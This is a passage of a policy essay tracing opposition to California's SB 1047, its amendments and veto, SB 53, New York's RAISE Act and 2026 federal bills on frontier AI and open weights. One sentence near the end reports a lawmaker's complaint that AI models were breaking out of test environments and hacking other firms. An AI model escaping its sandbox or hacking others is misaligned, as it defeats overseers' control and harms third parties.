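The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. By early June, the bill had lost its performance clause and covered a new model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, proposed further amendments. It also noted that the state's new office could revise the compute threshold starting in 2027 but could never change the $100 million threshold.

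Under the cost test, models trained with 10^26 operations would eventually fall outside the law, as cheaper computing brought the cost of such a run below $100 million. A coalition of critics objected to this in R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, arguing that one company could train a model just over the line and face regulation indefinitely, while a competitor training the same model six months later faced none. This is a fair complaint about consistency. Developers had feared nearly the opposite from the 2023 proposals, that a fixed threshold would cover more and more people.

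The committee abolished the safety determination, which Wiener had by then renamed a "limited duty exemption". The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) had called it a catch-22, arguing that developers had to judge a model before it existed and couldn't train it until they had done so. The second claim was wrong, because developers could train without the exemption if they took precautions. But the committee agreed that the timing was confusing, and it saw little sense in exempting some of the largest models. Every covered developer would now have to assess its model's risks. This simplified the bill but removed the easiest route to open release.

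The committee sided with the open-source developers on shutdown. Developers would have to be able to shut down only the copies and derivatives they controlled. The committee wrote that open-source users could "rest easy" because the models they downloaded would not contain a kill switch.

Fine-tuning was harder to deal with. The bill had to set how much fine-tuning would make a modified model the responsibility of whoever had modified it. Wiener first put this at 25% of the original training compute, and the committee replaced that with 3 × 10^25 operations. Below that threshold, the original developer had to take reasonable precautions against dangerous versions made by other people. The committee supported the bill but wrote of this duty, "It is not clear that this is possible." It noted that GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI said that about 200,000 tokens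 of fine-tuning begin to change a model's behaviour. That is one token for every 65 million in the original training. The committee responded by letting the state office lower the threshold later, which would shift responsibility from the original developer to people who fine-tune.

One of the June amendments made the bill more like a licensing law. From 2028, developers would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before they could use or release a covered model. The committee was still right that the bill did not create a "state-sponsored licensing regime", because the state would not have approved or rejected individual models. But a developer that no auditor would certify would have been in much the same position as one without a licence.

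### Howard and Ng

Jeremy Howard wrote to the bill's authors on 29 April. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (Howard, 2024), he repeated his 2023 call to regulate uses of AI instead of its development. He objected to the broad definition of a covered model, the duties on developers, the civil penalties and the fees.

On 17 June, Howard published a much more technical argument in *What policy makers need to know about AI*. He distinguished "release", when a developer hands over weights and code, from "deployment", when someone runs a system that uses them. Weights are a list of numbers and do nothing until somebody deploys them. He therefore wanted the bill to cover deployed systems, including those a company runs internally, but not release.

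Howard also thought the bill accidentally covered almost nothing. It defined an AI model as something that infers how to generate outputs that can "influence physical or virtual environments". He argued that a model trained only to predict missing words does not fit this definition. If lawmakers corrected it, he wrote, they would block all open frontier models, because nobody can show that a model is safe against every later modification. He had made the same argument about modification in 2023.

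Howard's reading of the definition was too clever. Text can influence a virtual environment, and a court would be reluctant to conclude that a law about large AI models applied to none of them. In April, he had made the opposite objection, that the definition was too broad. His point about modification was much better. He cited a version of the Chinese model Qwen 2 that had been fine-tuned for roughly 0.03% of the original training time. The fine-tuning changed the model's answers from describing Taiwan as an inseparable part of China to describing it as a sovereign state. Under the 25% rule, the original developer would have remained responsible for the altered model.

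Two days later, Howard added a correction. Staff of the Assembly's privacy committee had told him that the definition came from another bill, AB 2885, which had built it from existing definitions of AI systems. In *The definition of ‘Artificial Intelligence’ in SB 1047* (Howard, 2024), he took this as support for his proposal to replace "model" with "system" throughout. He had written in the first article that regulating only deployment would not reduce safety, but he now acknowledged that it "would not stop a bad actor from intentionally causing harm", and that lawmakers had to choose between control and access. He said he had foreseen this conflict when he wrote his 2023 essay.

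Andrew Ng made a similar argument with electric motors in *Blenders Versus Bombs*. A motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and Ng argued that motor makers would stop making useful motors if the law held them responsible for bombs. Citing Narayanan and Kapoor, he wrote that safety is a property of applications and not of models. The analogy overlooks that the version of the bill he was discussing covered only harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model, whereas an ordinary motor is easy to replace.

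In his next letter, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Ng discussed how the bill would work. Developers would have to describe, under penalty of perjury, the critical harms their models might cause, which leading researchers disagreed about. A jury might decide years later that precautions that had seemed reasonable were not. Ng also thought the Frontier Model Division's five-person board would be "a great target for lobbying and regulatory capture", and he objected to its power to change the fine-tuning threshold. He said he would welcome a ban on nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, watermarking standards, and more money for red-teaming.

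### The companies and the open-source groups

On 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer sent Wiener a fourteen-page letter arguing that the bill would burden start-ups, unconstitutionally interfere with commerce between states, and duplicate existing laws against bioweapons and cyberattacks (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). The firm asked Wiener to "seriously reconsider" the perjury clause and to focus any regulation on bad outcomes.

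Several of its claims were wrong. It said the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way, but the bill defined a developer as someone who trained or fine-tuned a model with enough compute to cross a threshold. It counted three existing models as over the fine-tuning threshold, although none was made by fine-tuning a covered model. It also claimed that the shutdown duty applied to models outside the developer's control, but the duty covered only derivatives that the developer controlled, and the bill classed even unmodified copies as derivatives.

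The letter made a stronger argument about perjury. An executive who must swear to a model's possible harms will ask lawyers for help, and the lawyers will recommend listing every conceivable risk, so the state would learn very little from the certificate. Large companies could absorb the legal costs more easily than small ones. Perjury requires a knowing falsehood, so nobody would have gone to prison for an honest mistake, but the fear of prosecution could still have affected what people wrote.

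The firm also reported that training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a successor to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would have crossed 10^26 operations in about eight months. The bill covered no open model in August 2024, but it could easily have covered Meta's next large one.

Meta therefore had more at stake than any other American company that published weights. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told lawmakers in a letter that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses" and depend on standards that did not exist. The European Audiovisual Observatory quoted his letter while the bill was before the Assembly. In the letter that R Street published, the coalition accepted that SB 1047 would not ban any existing open model, but called it "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier" and asked Wiener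 to change the bill substantially or withdraw it.

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face were more conciliatory when they wrote to Wiener on 8 August. They praised his plan for a public computing cluster and offered to help improve the bill. Mozilla published the letter, which made four main requests:

- Define "reasonable assurance", the standard that developers' safety plans had to meet, together with open-source developers, academics and businesses.
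- Reconsider duties that a developer acting in good faith might be unable to meet, such as naming tests that would prove a model's derivatives safe.
- Require the Frontier Model Division to update the definition of a covered model regularly, so that rules would loosen for models that proved harmless.
- Broaden the definition of open source to include models released with some restrictions.

None of these would have ended the bill. However, the groups also wrote that it needed significant changes to its "fundamental structure".

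### Academics on both sides

Fei-Fei Li published the best-known academic attack on the bill, *California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem*, on 6 August (Li, 2024). She argued that it would hurt smaller developers, who were "already at a disadvantage to today's tech giants" (quoted in Fortune, 2024), and worried about what a kill switch would do to open source. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the bill required only reasonable safeguards against specific, very serious harms. Li also had a commercial interest through her start-up, World Labs, which had raised $230 million.

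CalChamber (2024), which also opposed the bill, reported on 9 August that faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from several University of California campuses had signed a statement against it. The same article described a letter from Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from San Jose, who thought the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrable ones such as misinformation and discrimination. She also expected it to harm open source and urged the legislature to set it aside for further study. Eight members of Congress later asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, opposed it too.

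Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to state leaders on 7 August in support of the bill. Lessig had founded Creative Commons, which promotes free sharing of creative work, so not every advocate of openness opposed the bill. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They pointed out that it had no licensing regime, required no permission from a government agency, relied on companies' own risk assessments, and did not make companies strictly liable for a catastrophe. In 2023, Bengio and Hinton had wanted governments to prepare licensing powers, a much stronger measure. Bengio also replied directly to Li in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024).

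### What opponents won in August

Wiener amended the bill again on 15 August. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explained the changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, where he was senior policy counsel. Many of them matched what opponents had asked for:

| Objection | Who raised it | Position after 15 August |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perjury | Ng, Andreessen Horowitz | Removed; ordinary law on false statements to public agencies applied |
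| Frontier Model Division | Ng, Andreessen Horowitz, the R Street coalition | Abolished; an existing agency took over its main tasks, under a larger board |
| Vague "reasonable assurance" | Mozilla and its partners, Andreessen Horowitz | Replaced by "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law |
| Duties for people who fine-tune | Andreessen Horowitz, Ng | None for anyone spending under $10 million on computing |
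| Penalties without harm | Howard, in a broader objection to civil penalties | Available only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Responsibility for strangers' misuse | Howard, Ng, Andreessen Horowitz | Narrowed to harms that the developer caused or "materially enabled" |
| Regulating models instead of uses | Howard, Ng, CalChamber | Unchanged |

The $10 million floor was generous, at about three times the upper estimate of what Meta spent on computing to train Llama 2 70B, and no agency could have lowered it. It protected people who fine-tune but did little for the company that released the weights, which still had to take reasonable care over what others did with budgets below the floor. The new wording on "materially enabled" harm helped that company more, because the original developer would not have been liable if an attacker could just as easily have built the dangerous model from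 scratch.

Wiener said he had addressed the "core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry" (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). Astral Codex Ten recounted that Anthropic had been ambivalent about an earlier version but supported the bill after Wiener accepted many of its suggestions. Elon Musk's xAI also supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

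The open-source groups mostly kept their objections after the bill was amended. On 30 August, the day after it passed, Mozilla said it hoped Newsom would consider the "serious harms" the bill might do to open source. The AI Alliance said the concerns it had raised in May remained. An open letter in September, *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, also argued that the bill would stifle open-source development. Supporters, however, thought the amendments had substantially resolved the worries about open source, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

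This has two plausible explanations. Some opponents rejected any duty that applied to a model, and no amendment could have satisfied them without turning SB 1047 into a different bill. Ng and Howard had said so. Others, such as Mozilla and its partners, had asked for specific changes and got some of them. They could still reasonably object that the bill held developers responsible for models they could no longer control, although this objection applied only to open models that cost more than $100 million in computing.

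The large companies' position is also evidence against the idea that licences united the opposition. Sam Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, yet OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which did not include one. Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* suggested that this was because a licence can protect established companies from competitors, while liability exposes them to lawsuits. On this view, Wiener had replaced licensing, which some large companies could accept, with liability, which they disliked, without winning over the small developers who feared both.

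### Did opponents bring up the licensing proposals?

Andreessen Horowitz's letter, the R Street coalition's letter, and the joint letter from Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face do not mention any safety group's licensing proposal. Andreessen Horowitz compared the bill to the EU's AI Act and to American export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s. Ng cited Narayanan and Kapoor on safety but not their essay against licensing. The Center for AI Safety's political arm was openly sponsoring the bill, so if the low thresholds proposed in 2023 motivated these organisations, they passed up an obvious chance to cite them.

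Howard came closest to making the connection. He presented SB 1047 as a continuation of the argument in his 2023 essay on *Frontier AI Regulation*. He also wrote in June 2024 that some in the AI safety community strongly opposed open release of the most powerful models and would therefore resist his amendments. His claim concerned what safety advocates wanted, and it was accurate for some of them.

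Other critics focused on the sponsors' beliefs. After the veto, From the New World quoted a journalist who noted that Dan Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 80%. The quoted passage attributed the bill to Hendrycks's pessimism and did not mention his group's 2023 request for licences.

Opponents could also see who supported the bill. The Future Society and Gladstone AI were on the list of supporters in June. In September the Center for AI Policy, which had written the licensing bill of April 2024, organised a letter to Newsom, *Governor Newsom Must Support SB 1047* (2024), that described SB 1047 as "remarkably light-touch". An open-source developer who knew these groups' earlier plans might well have suspected that SB 1047 was a first step. The Assembly committee apparently thought that people were confusing SB 1047 with stricter proposals,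 because it made a point of denying that the bill licensed AI or banned models above a compute threshold. TIME reported in August that some critics still believed open models would need a kill switch. That is indirect evidence that fears from stricter proposals carried over, but it doesn't show where the fears came from.

The bill's opponents overlapped more with those of the executive order. After the veto, Ng thanked the people who had done most to defeat the bill in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*. He named Martin Casado, who "organized significant community efforts", Yann LeCun, Marc Andreessen, and Garry Tan of Y Combinator. All four had criticised the order or signed the letter against it in 2023. He also thanked Li, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, and a few others. Even after the amendments, Ng still called SB 1047 a mistake for regulating technology instead of applications,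 and described the testing it required as "security theater".

### The veto

The Assembly approved the final text by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed the next day by 30 to 9. On 9 September, at least 113 current and former employees of AI companies wrote to Newsom in support of the bill, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Many of them had employers whose lobbyists opposed it.

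Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it selected models by cost and computing power. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he argued, so a law covering only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used the system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules that were based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and that could keep up with the technology.

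Newsom rejected some of the opponents' other arguments. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted", and thought the state might be justified in acting without Congress. He did not mention open source, licences, perjury or liability in his veto message.

Newsom's reasons conflict with each other. If small models can be just as dangerous, the obvious remedy is to cover more of them, which would have alarmed open-source developers far more than SB 1047 did. His complaint about basic functions is also weak, because the bill required developers to assess a model for catastrophic harms, whatever its ordinary uses. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be dangerous even if most people used it to write emails. Newsom had a stronger argument when he doubted that a compute threshold could track risk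 for long, as Hooker had argued in July, although the bill let an agency revise the threshold.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill in his veto message both for not going far enough and for going too far. He said he would have liked to hear these criticisms while the bill could still be amended. He promised to work with Newsom's new expert group the following year, and in 2025 he carried a narrower successor, SB 53.

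## Did opposition shrink when later bills dropped licensing?

Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Several companies and critics that had fought SB 1047 accepted SB 53, or at least fought it less hard. Dropping licensing can't explain the weaker opposition, because neither bill required a licence.

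### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as SB 1047 did, and puts most of its duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, whereas under SB 1047 a 10% penalty on a model that cost $100 million to train would have been $10 million.

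SB 53 lets a company publish its model weights without seeking permission. The company's plan must cover the security of unreleased weights, but this does not prevent it from releasing them. The company also does not have to be able to shut a model down or answer for what others do with modified copies, the duties in SB 1047 that had most worried open-source developers.

New York's RAISE Act was stricter than SB 53 when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a standard that is harder to meet for open models than for closed ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

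The responses were mixed:

- Anthropic, which had been ambivalent about SB 1047 until Wiener amended it, endorsed SB 53 before the final vote. One of its founders, Jack Clark, thought the RAISE Act too broad in June 2025, but the company expressed support when Hochul signed it.
- Dean Ball, who writes the Hyperdimensional newsletter and had criticised SB 1047, wrote that the drafters of SB 53 had respected technical reality and shown some restraint.
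- OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had made certain federal or European safety commitments. It welcomed both laws after the governors signed them, and Meta called SB 53 a positive step.
- Andreessen Horowitz stayed opposed. It objected to states making rules for a national market, and to rules on how companies develop AI instead of how people use it. Anjney Midha, then a general partner at the firm, called the RAISE Act stupid. Leading the Future, a political fund that the firm helped to finance, made the bill's author, Alex Bores, its first target when he ran for Congress.

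The academic critics also got much of what they wanted. SB 53 drew on the report that Fei-Fei Li helped lead after the veto. Li did not necessarily endorse the law, but it was much closer to her recommendations than SB 1047 was.

By June 2026, a frontier developer, apparently OpenAI, had proposed a blueprint that would write SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law and then stop states from making their own rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) analysed the blueprint and called this "reverse federalism". A company that proposes such a deal accepts the duties in those laws, but it has a good reason to, since the deal would protect it from stricter state laws later. For now, California's choices still matter because they affect how other governments regulate frontier AI, as Ziosi argued in *Trust but Verify* (2026).

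Open-source developers sometimes dropped their objections when lawmakers fixed a specific problem. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) gives an example from outside frontier AI. A 2025 California law required operating systems to ask users for their age and pass an age range to apps. This made sense for Apple or Microsoft, but volunteers maintain many versions of Linux, some of which have no central user accounts. After open-source groups complained, legislators exempted systems that people may freely copy, redistribute and modify. Slater concluded that a developer's duties should depend on its "actual knowledge and control". SB 53 comes much closer to that standard than SB 1047 did.

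### Permits return in a smaller form

The Center for AI Policy kept licensing when it redrafted its model legislation in April 2025. Private auditors would certify that a frontier model had adequate safeguards. A new federal office would review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. The redraft also set security standards for AI data centres and required them to know their customers. It added compensation for innocent parties to its emergency powers, which answered a small part of the criticism of the 2024 bill.

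Publishing weights is a way of deploying a model, so an open developer would presumably have needed a permit too. The group's announcement does not mention open weights. But few developers would have had to worry about this, because the redraft exempted anyone who spent less than $1 billion on training. On A100 chips at $2 an hour and 40% of their peak speed, that buys:

($10^9 ÷ $2) × 3,600 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 2.2 × 10^26 operations

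This is about six times the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and more than 200 times the 10^24 at which the 2024 bill began to apply. Newer chips would raise the figure further. The redraft would therefore have required licenses but left existing open models alone, which is roughly what the group's critics had asked Larsen for in 2023. Their response could have shown whether they objected to permits or to low thresholds, but Congress never took up the redraft, so they had little reason to respond.

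Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who had called for licensing in 2023, proposed a federal testing program instead on the day Newsom signed SB 53. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems, and no one could deploy such a system without taking part. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

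The bill explicitly counts open-source release as deployment, so a developer would have to join the testing programme before publishing weights. However, it sets no standard that a model must pass, so a developer that cooperated could apparently publish a model that had done badly in the tests. The bill also sets no deadline for finishing the tests, and officials might argue that a developer hasn't fully taken part until they are done, which would make the testing rule more like a licence.

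Two other provisions should have concerned open-source developers. The bill counts anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system as its developer and has no revenue floor like SB 53's, so a small team that heavily fine-tuned a covered open model might have had to join the programme before sharing its version. The Energy Secretary would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, including recommendations on "licensing requirements". Narayanan and colleagues had worried in 2023 that a register of models would be a stepping stone to licences, and this provision wrote that possible next step into the bill.

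### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It came within weeks of the Illinois bill and a White House order on AI security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft led in July to a narrower bill on frontier models, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

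The FRONTIER Act would license auditors instead of models. Its compute threshold is 10^26 operations, but most duties apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Those developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. Government-licensed organisations would also assess developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending.

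The bill lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had offered a model through an API would have to reassess it before posting the weights, and disclose the change, but would not need approval. This seems reasonable, given how easily fine-tuning removes safeguards.

The drafters also adopted some of the critics' ideas. Their definition of catastrophic risk excludes information already available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, which is close to the idea of marginal risk that Kapoor and colleagues had promoted. A developer's safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a developer of open models could cite the benefits of openness. Officials could raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them, whereas the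 2024 model bill had favoured stricter rules.

The bill would still allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and emergency orders against developers when a catastrophe is imminent, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Such an order could stop an American company from hosting an open model, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

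### Power to block a release

In September 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would go further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that companies would have to design the most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

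The senators had published no text by mid-September, so nobody outside the talks could say how the bill would treat open weights. A power to block releases differs from licensing because the developer can go ahead unless officials intervene. With open weights, though, officials would have to intervene before publication, and a cautious government would probably want notice and time to test the model. The longer the notice and testing take, the less the difference from licensing matters to a developer.

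On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other safety advocates, including the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's political arm, wrote to the Senate asking for binding government safety standards, compulsory independent audits and continued freedom for states to pass stronger laws. The Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute had asked for licences in 2023. The letter doesn't mention licences or open weights, but the groups called their requests a minimum, so some may still have wanted more.

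Two stronger proposals arrived in December. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had outlined the SAFE AI Act in November, and Targeted News Service dates the discussion draft to 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the same week.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act as a "full-on licensing regime", with approval required before a model's release. By its account, the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Some critics say that the SAFE AI Act, like MONITOR, would require permission to publish a model. They are wrong about the bill's form, which is a testing rule with a veto, but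 closer to the truth about its effect, because a developer could not lawfully publish a model that failed the standards.

How much this would restrict open weights depends on what the standards require. If they limited what a model can do, the developer of an open model could meet them by showing that the model is too weak to help with a biological weapon, even after fine-tuning. If they also required safeguards that users can't remove, no capable open model could pass. The deployment rubrics in the 2024 model bill required such safeguards.

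Besides regulating release, the draft would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, and require people to keep overseeing AI research, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI development. Hashim and colleagues, who favour strong rules, complained that most of the measures would take 18 months to start. The sponsors put more stress on restraint. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) refers to due process and "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers, and Maloy said the bill would bring in outsiders to check the companies' work.

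### The open-weights letter of July 2026

The largest public defence of open models came from industry, in a letter to American policymakers that Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other organisations published on 24 July 2026. The original list of signatories in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* includes Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, Mozilla, Hugging Face and Y Combinator, all of which had opposed or criticised SB 1047. IBM, Dell, Palantir and the Linux Foundation also appear.

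Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the following weekend, although both mostly sell closed models. EleutherAI and GitHub also signed. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

The signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", for much the same reasons that Seger and colleagues had given in 2023. But they argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked the government to:

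- help start-ups and researchers get computing power
- pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools
- avoid "premature restrictions on open models"
- protect distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output, while dealing separately with unlawful copying.

Concern about Chinese models prompted the letter. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model. Four days before the letter appeared, news reports said the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then raised the possibility of sanctions, and a White House official accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the output of Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*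 (2026) adds that the Commerce Department had earlier considered putting several Chinese labs on a trade blacklist, which would have required American companies to get a licence to use the labs' models. Trade policy therefore posed a real threat of licensing for open models, without using a compute threshold or safety test.

The signatories did not mention China, Moonshot or any safety group. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) also read the letter as an answer to the administration's plans. In *Open letters about AI development*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought it was meant to counter any wish in the government to limit open weights over "safety" concerns. These readings differ slightly but are compatible, since officials could worry about both China and safety. Neither writer traces the letter to the campaigns of 2023.

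Two bills in Congress could also have made companies keener to sign. The text of the FRONTIER Act is dated 22 July, and *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on 23 July that House members wanted the government to be able to shut down or restrict risky models. But 25 organisations would have struggled to agree on a three-page letter in a day or two, and the news reports from that week link the letter to the Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies presented open weights as a way to keep America's lead in technology.

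Many signatories also had good financial reasons to oppose a ban, whatever they thought about AI risk. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to anyone who runs a model, and cloud companies rent out the machines. Start-ups that build on Chinese open models would have lost a cheap supplier.

### Anthropic's separate position

Anthropic was the only leading American developer that didn't sign. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, responded that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wanted export controls on powerful chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for sufficiently powerful models, whether open or closed.

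Masnick wasn't persuaded. He wrote in his headline that Anthropic wanted to ban everything that makes open models good, and he pointed out that the company had never released an open model. His criticism overstates the disagreement, because the signatories also accepted action against unlawful copying, and Amodei's testing rule would not restrict weaker open models. The rule's effect on stronger ones depends, as with the SAFE draft, on whether models are tested with or without their safeguards.

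Anthropic also disappointed safety advocates in October 2026, when *Politico* published a draft federal bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than under existing law. Anthropic had supported both of Wiener's bills, so a company's support for a state law does not reliably predict what it will later want from Congress.

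### What changed besides the bills

The record of four companies shows how poorly their positions follow the strictness of a proposal:

| Company | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 | Federal debate, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Opposed | Signed the open-weights letter |
| Meta | Opposed | Mildly positive after signature | Signed the open-weights letter |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Sought an alternative, then welcomed it | Asked for mandatory rules and signed the letter |
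| Anthropic | Supported after amendments | Supported | Circulated a weaker bill and did not sign the letter |

OpenAI's position is the hardest to explain by how strict the rules were. In 2024 it opposed a bill that did not require licences. But according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026), in September 2026 it asked Congress for compulsory testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates". A gate that a model must pass before release is stricter than anything in SB 53, and may be stricter than SB 1047. OpenAI may have preferred one federal rule to many state ones, or its view of the danger may have changed.

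Models had become more dangerous. According to LawAI, Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model led her to back a federal bill. Jacobs complained that companies' models were breaking out of test environments and hacking other firms. In 2023 Larsen thought that probably no existing model could cause a catastrophe, so a critic could reasonably have opposed licences then and supported testing in 2026 on the same principles.

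The federal government had changed too. Trump had revoked Biden's order, but by late 2026 Hashim and colleagues thought that a law requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. Companies compare a bill with what they expect without it, so if officials already influence releases informally, a statute with clear tests and a right of appeal may look like an improvement.

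Competition with China also changed the argument about open weights. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026), Chinese labs had become "the global default for open-weight AI". Jeremy Howard and Clément Delangue, who had both opposed SB 1047, signed The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models as a way to regain leadership. In 2023 Howard had mainly warned about concentrated power. Rivalry with China gave open-source developers another argument, which could appeal to politicians who cared little about concentrated power.

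Too much changed at once for the comparison to isolate the effect of licensing. But removing licences doesn't seem to have been enough to win critics over, since Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, none of which required them. The softer response to SB 53 from OpenAI, Meta and Ball seems better explained by what Wiener removed between SB 1047 and SB 53, above all responsibility for harm done with a model after release. The December 2026 proposals could provide a cleaner test. FRONTIER, SAFE and MONITOR differ in how much say they give the government over a release, and critics will judge them under the same president, with the same models and the same Chinese competitors. If Mozilla or Hugging Face accepted FRONTIER and fought MONITOR, that would be much better evidence that licensing itself drives their opposition.

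## Would the opposition have formed anyway?

In 2023, effective accelerationism (e/acc) was mostly anonymous Twitter accounts. Its followers want technology, above all AI, to advance as fast as possible. By 2024, one of the movement's founders sat on the board of a new lobbying group in Washington, and some very rich investors were saying similar things. Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI with friends among both accelerationists and safety advocates, thought the safety advocates had largely provoked this opposition themselves.

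### Ngo's argument

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that increase its power, whatever its motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments, and tries to stop developers from releasing model weights. Ngo argued that outsiders can't verify anyone's motives, so they judge a proposal by who would gain power from it, and they resist it. He listed an accelerationist movement focused on open-source AI as one result.

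When one reader couldn't see how safety advocates had caused e/acc, Ngo replied in the comments on the post that the movement had come together to defend open source, partly because safety advocates had attacked open source. He called this a "massive own goal". People can disagree for years without organising, and Ngo wrote that it is much easier to form a movement when you have an enemy. He thought safety advocates' hostility to open source was "perhaps the single biggest driver" in turning the online accelerationists into a political force.

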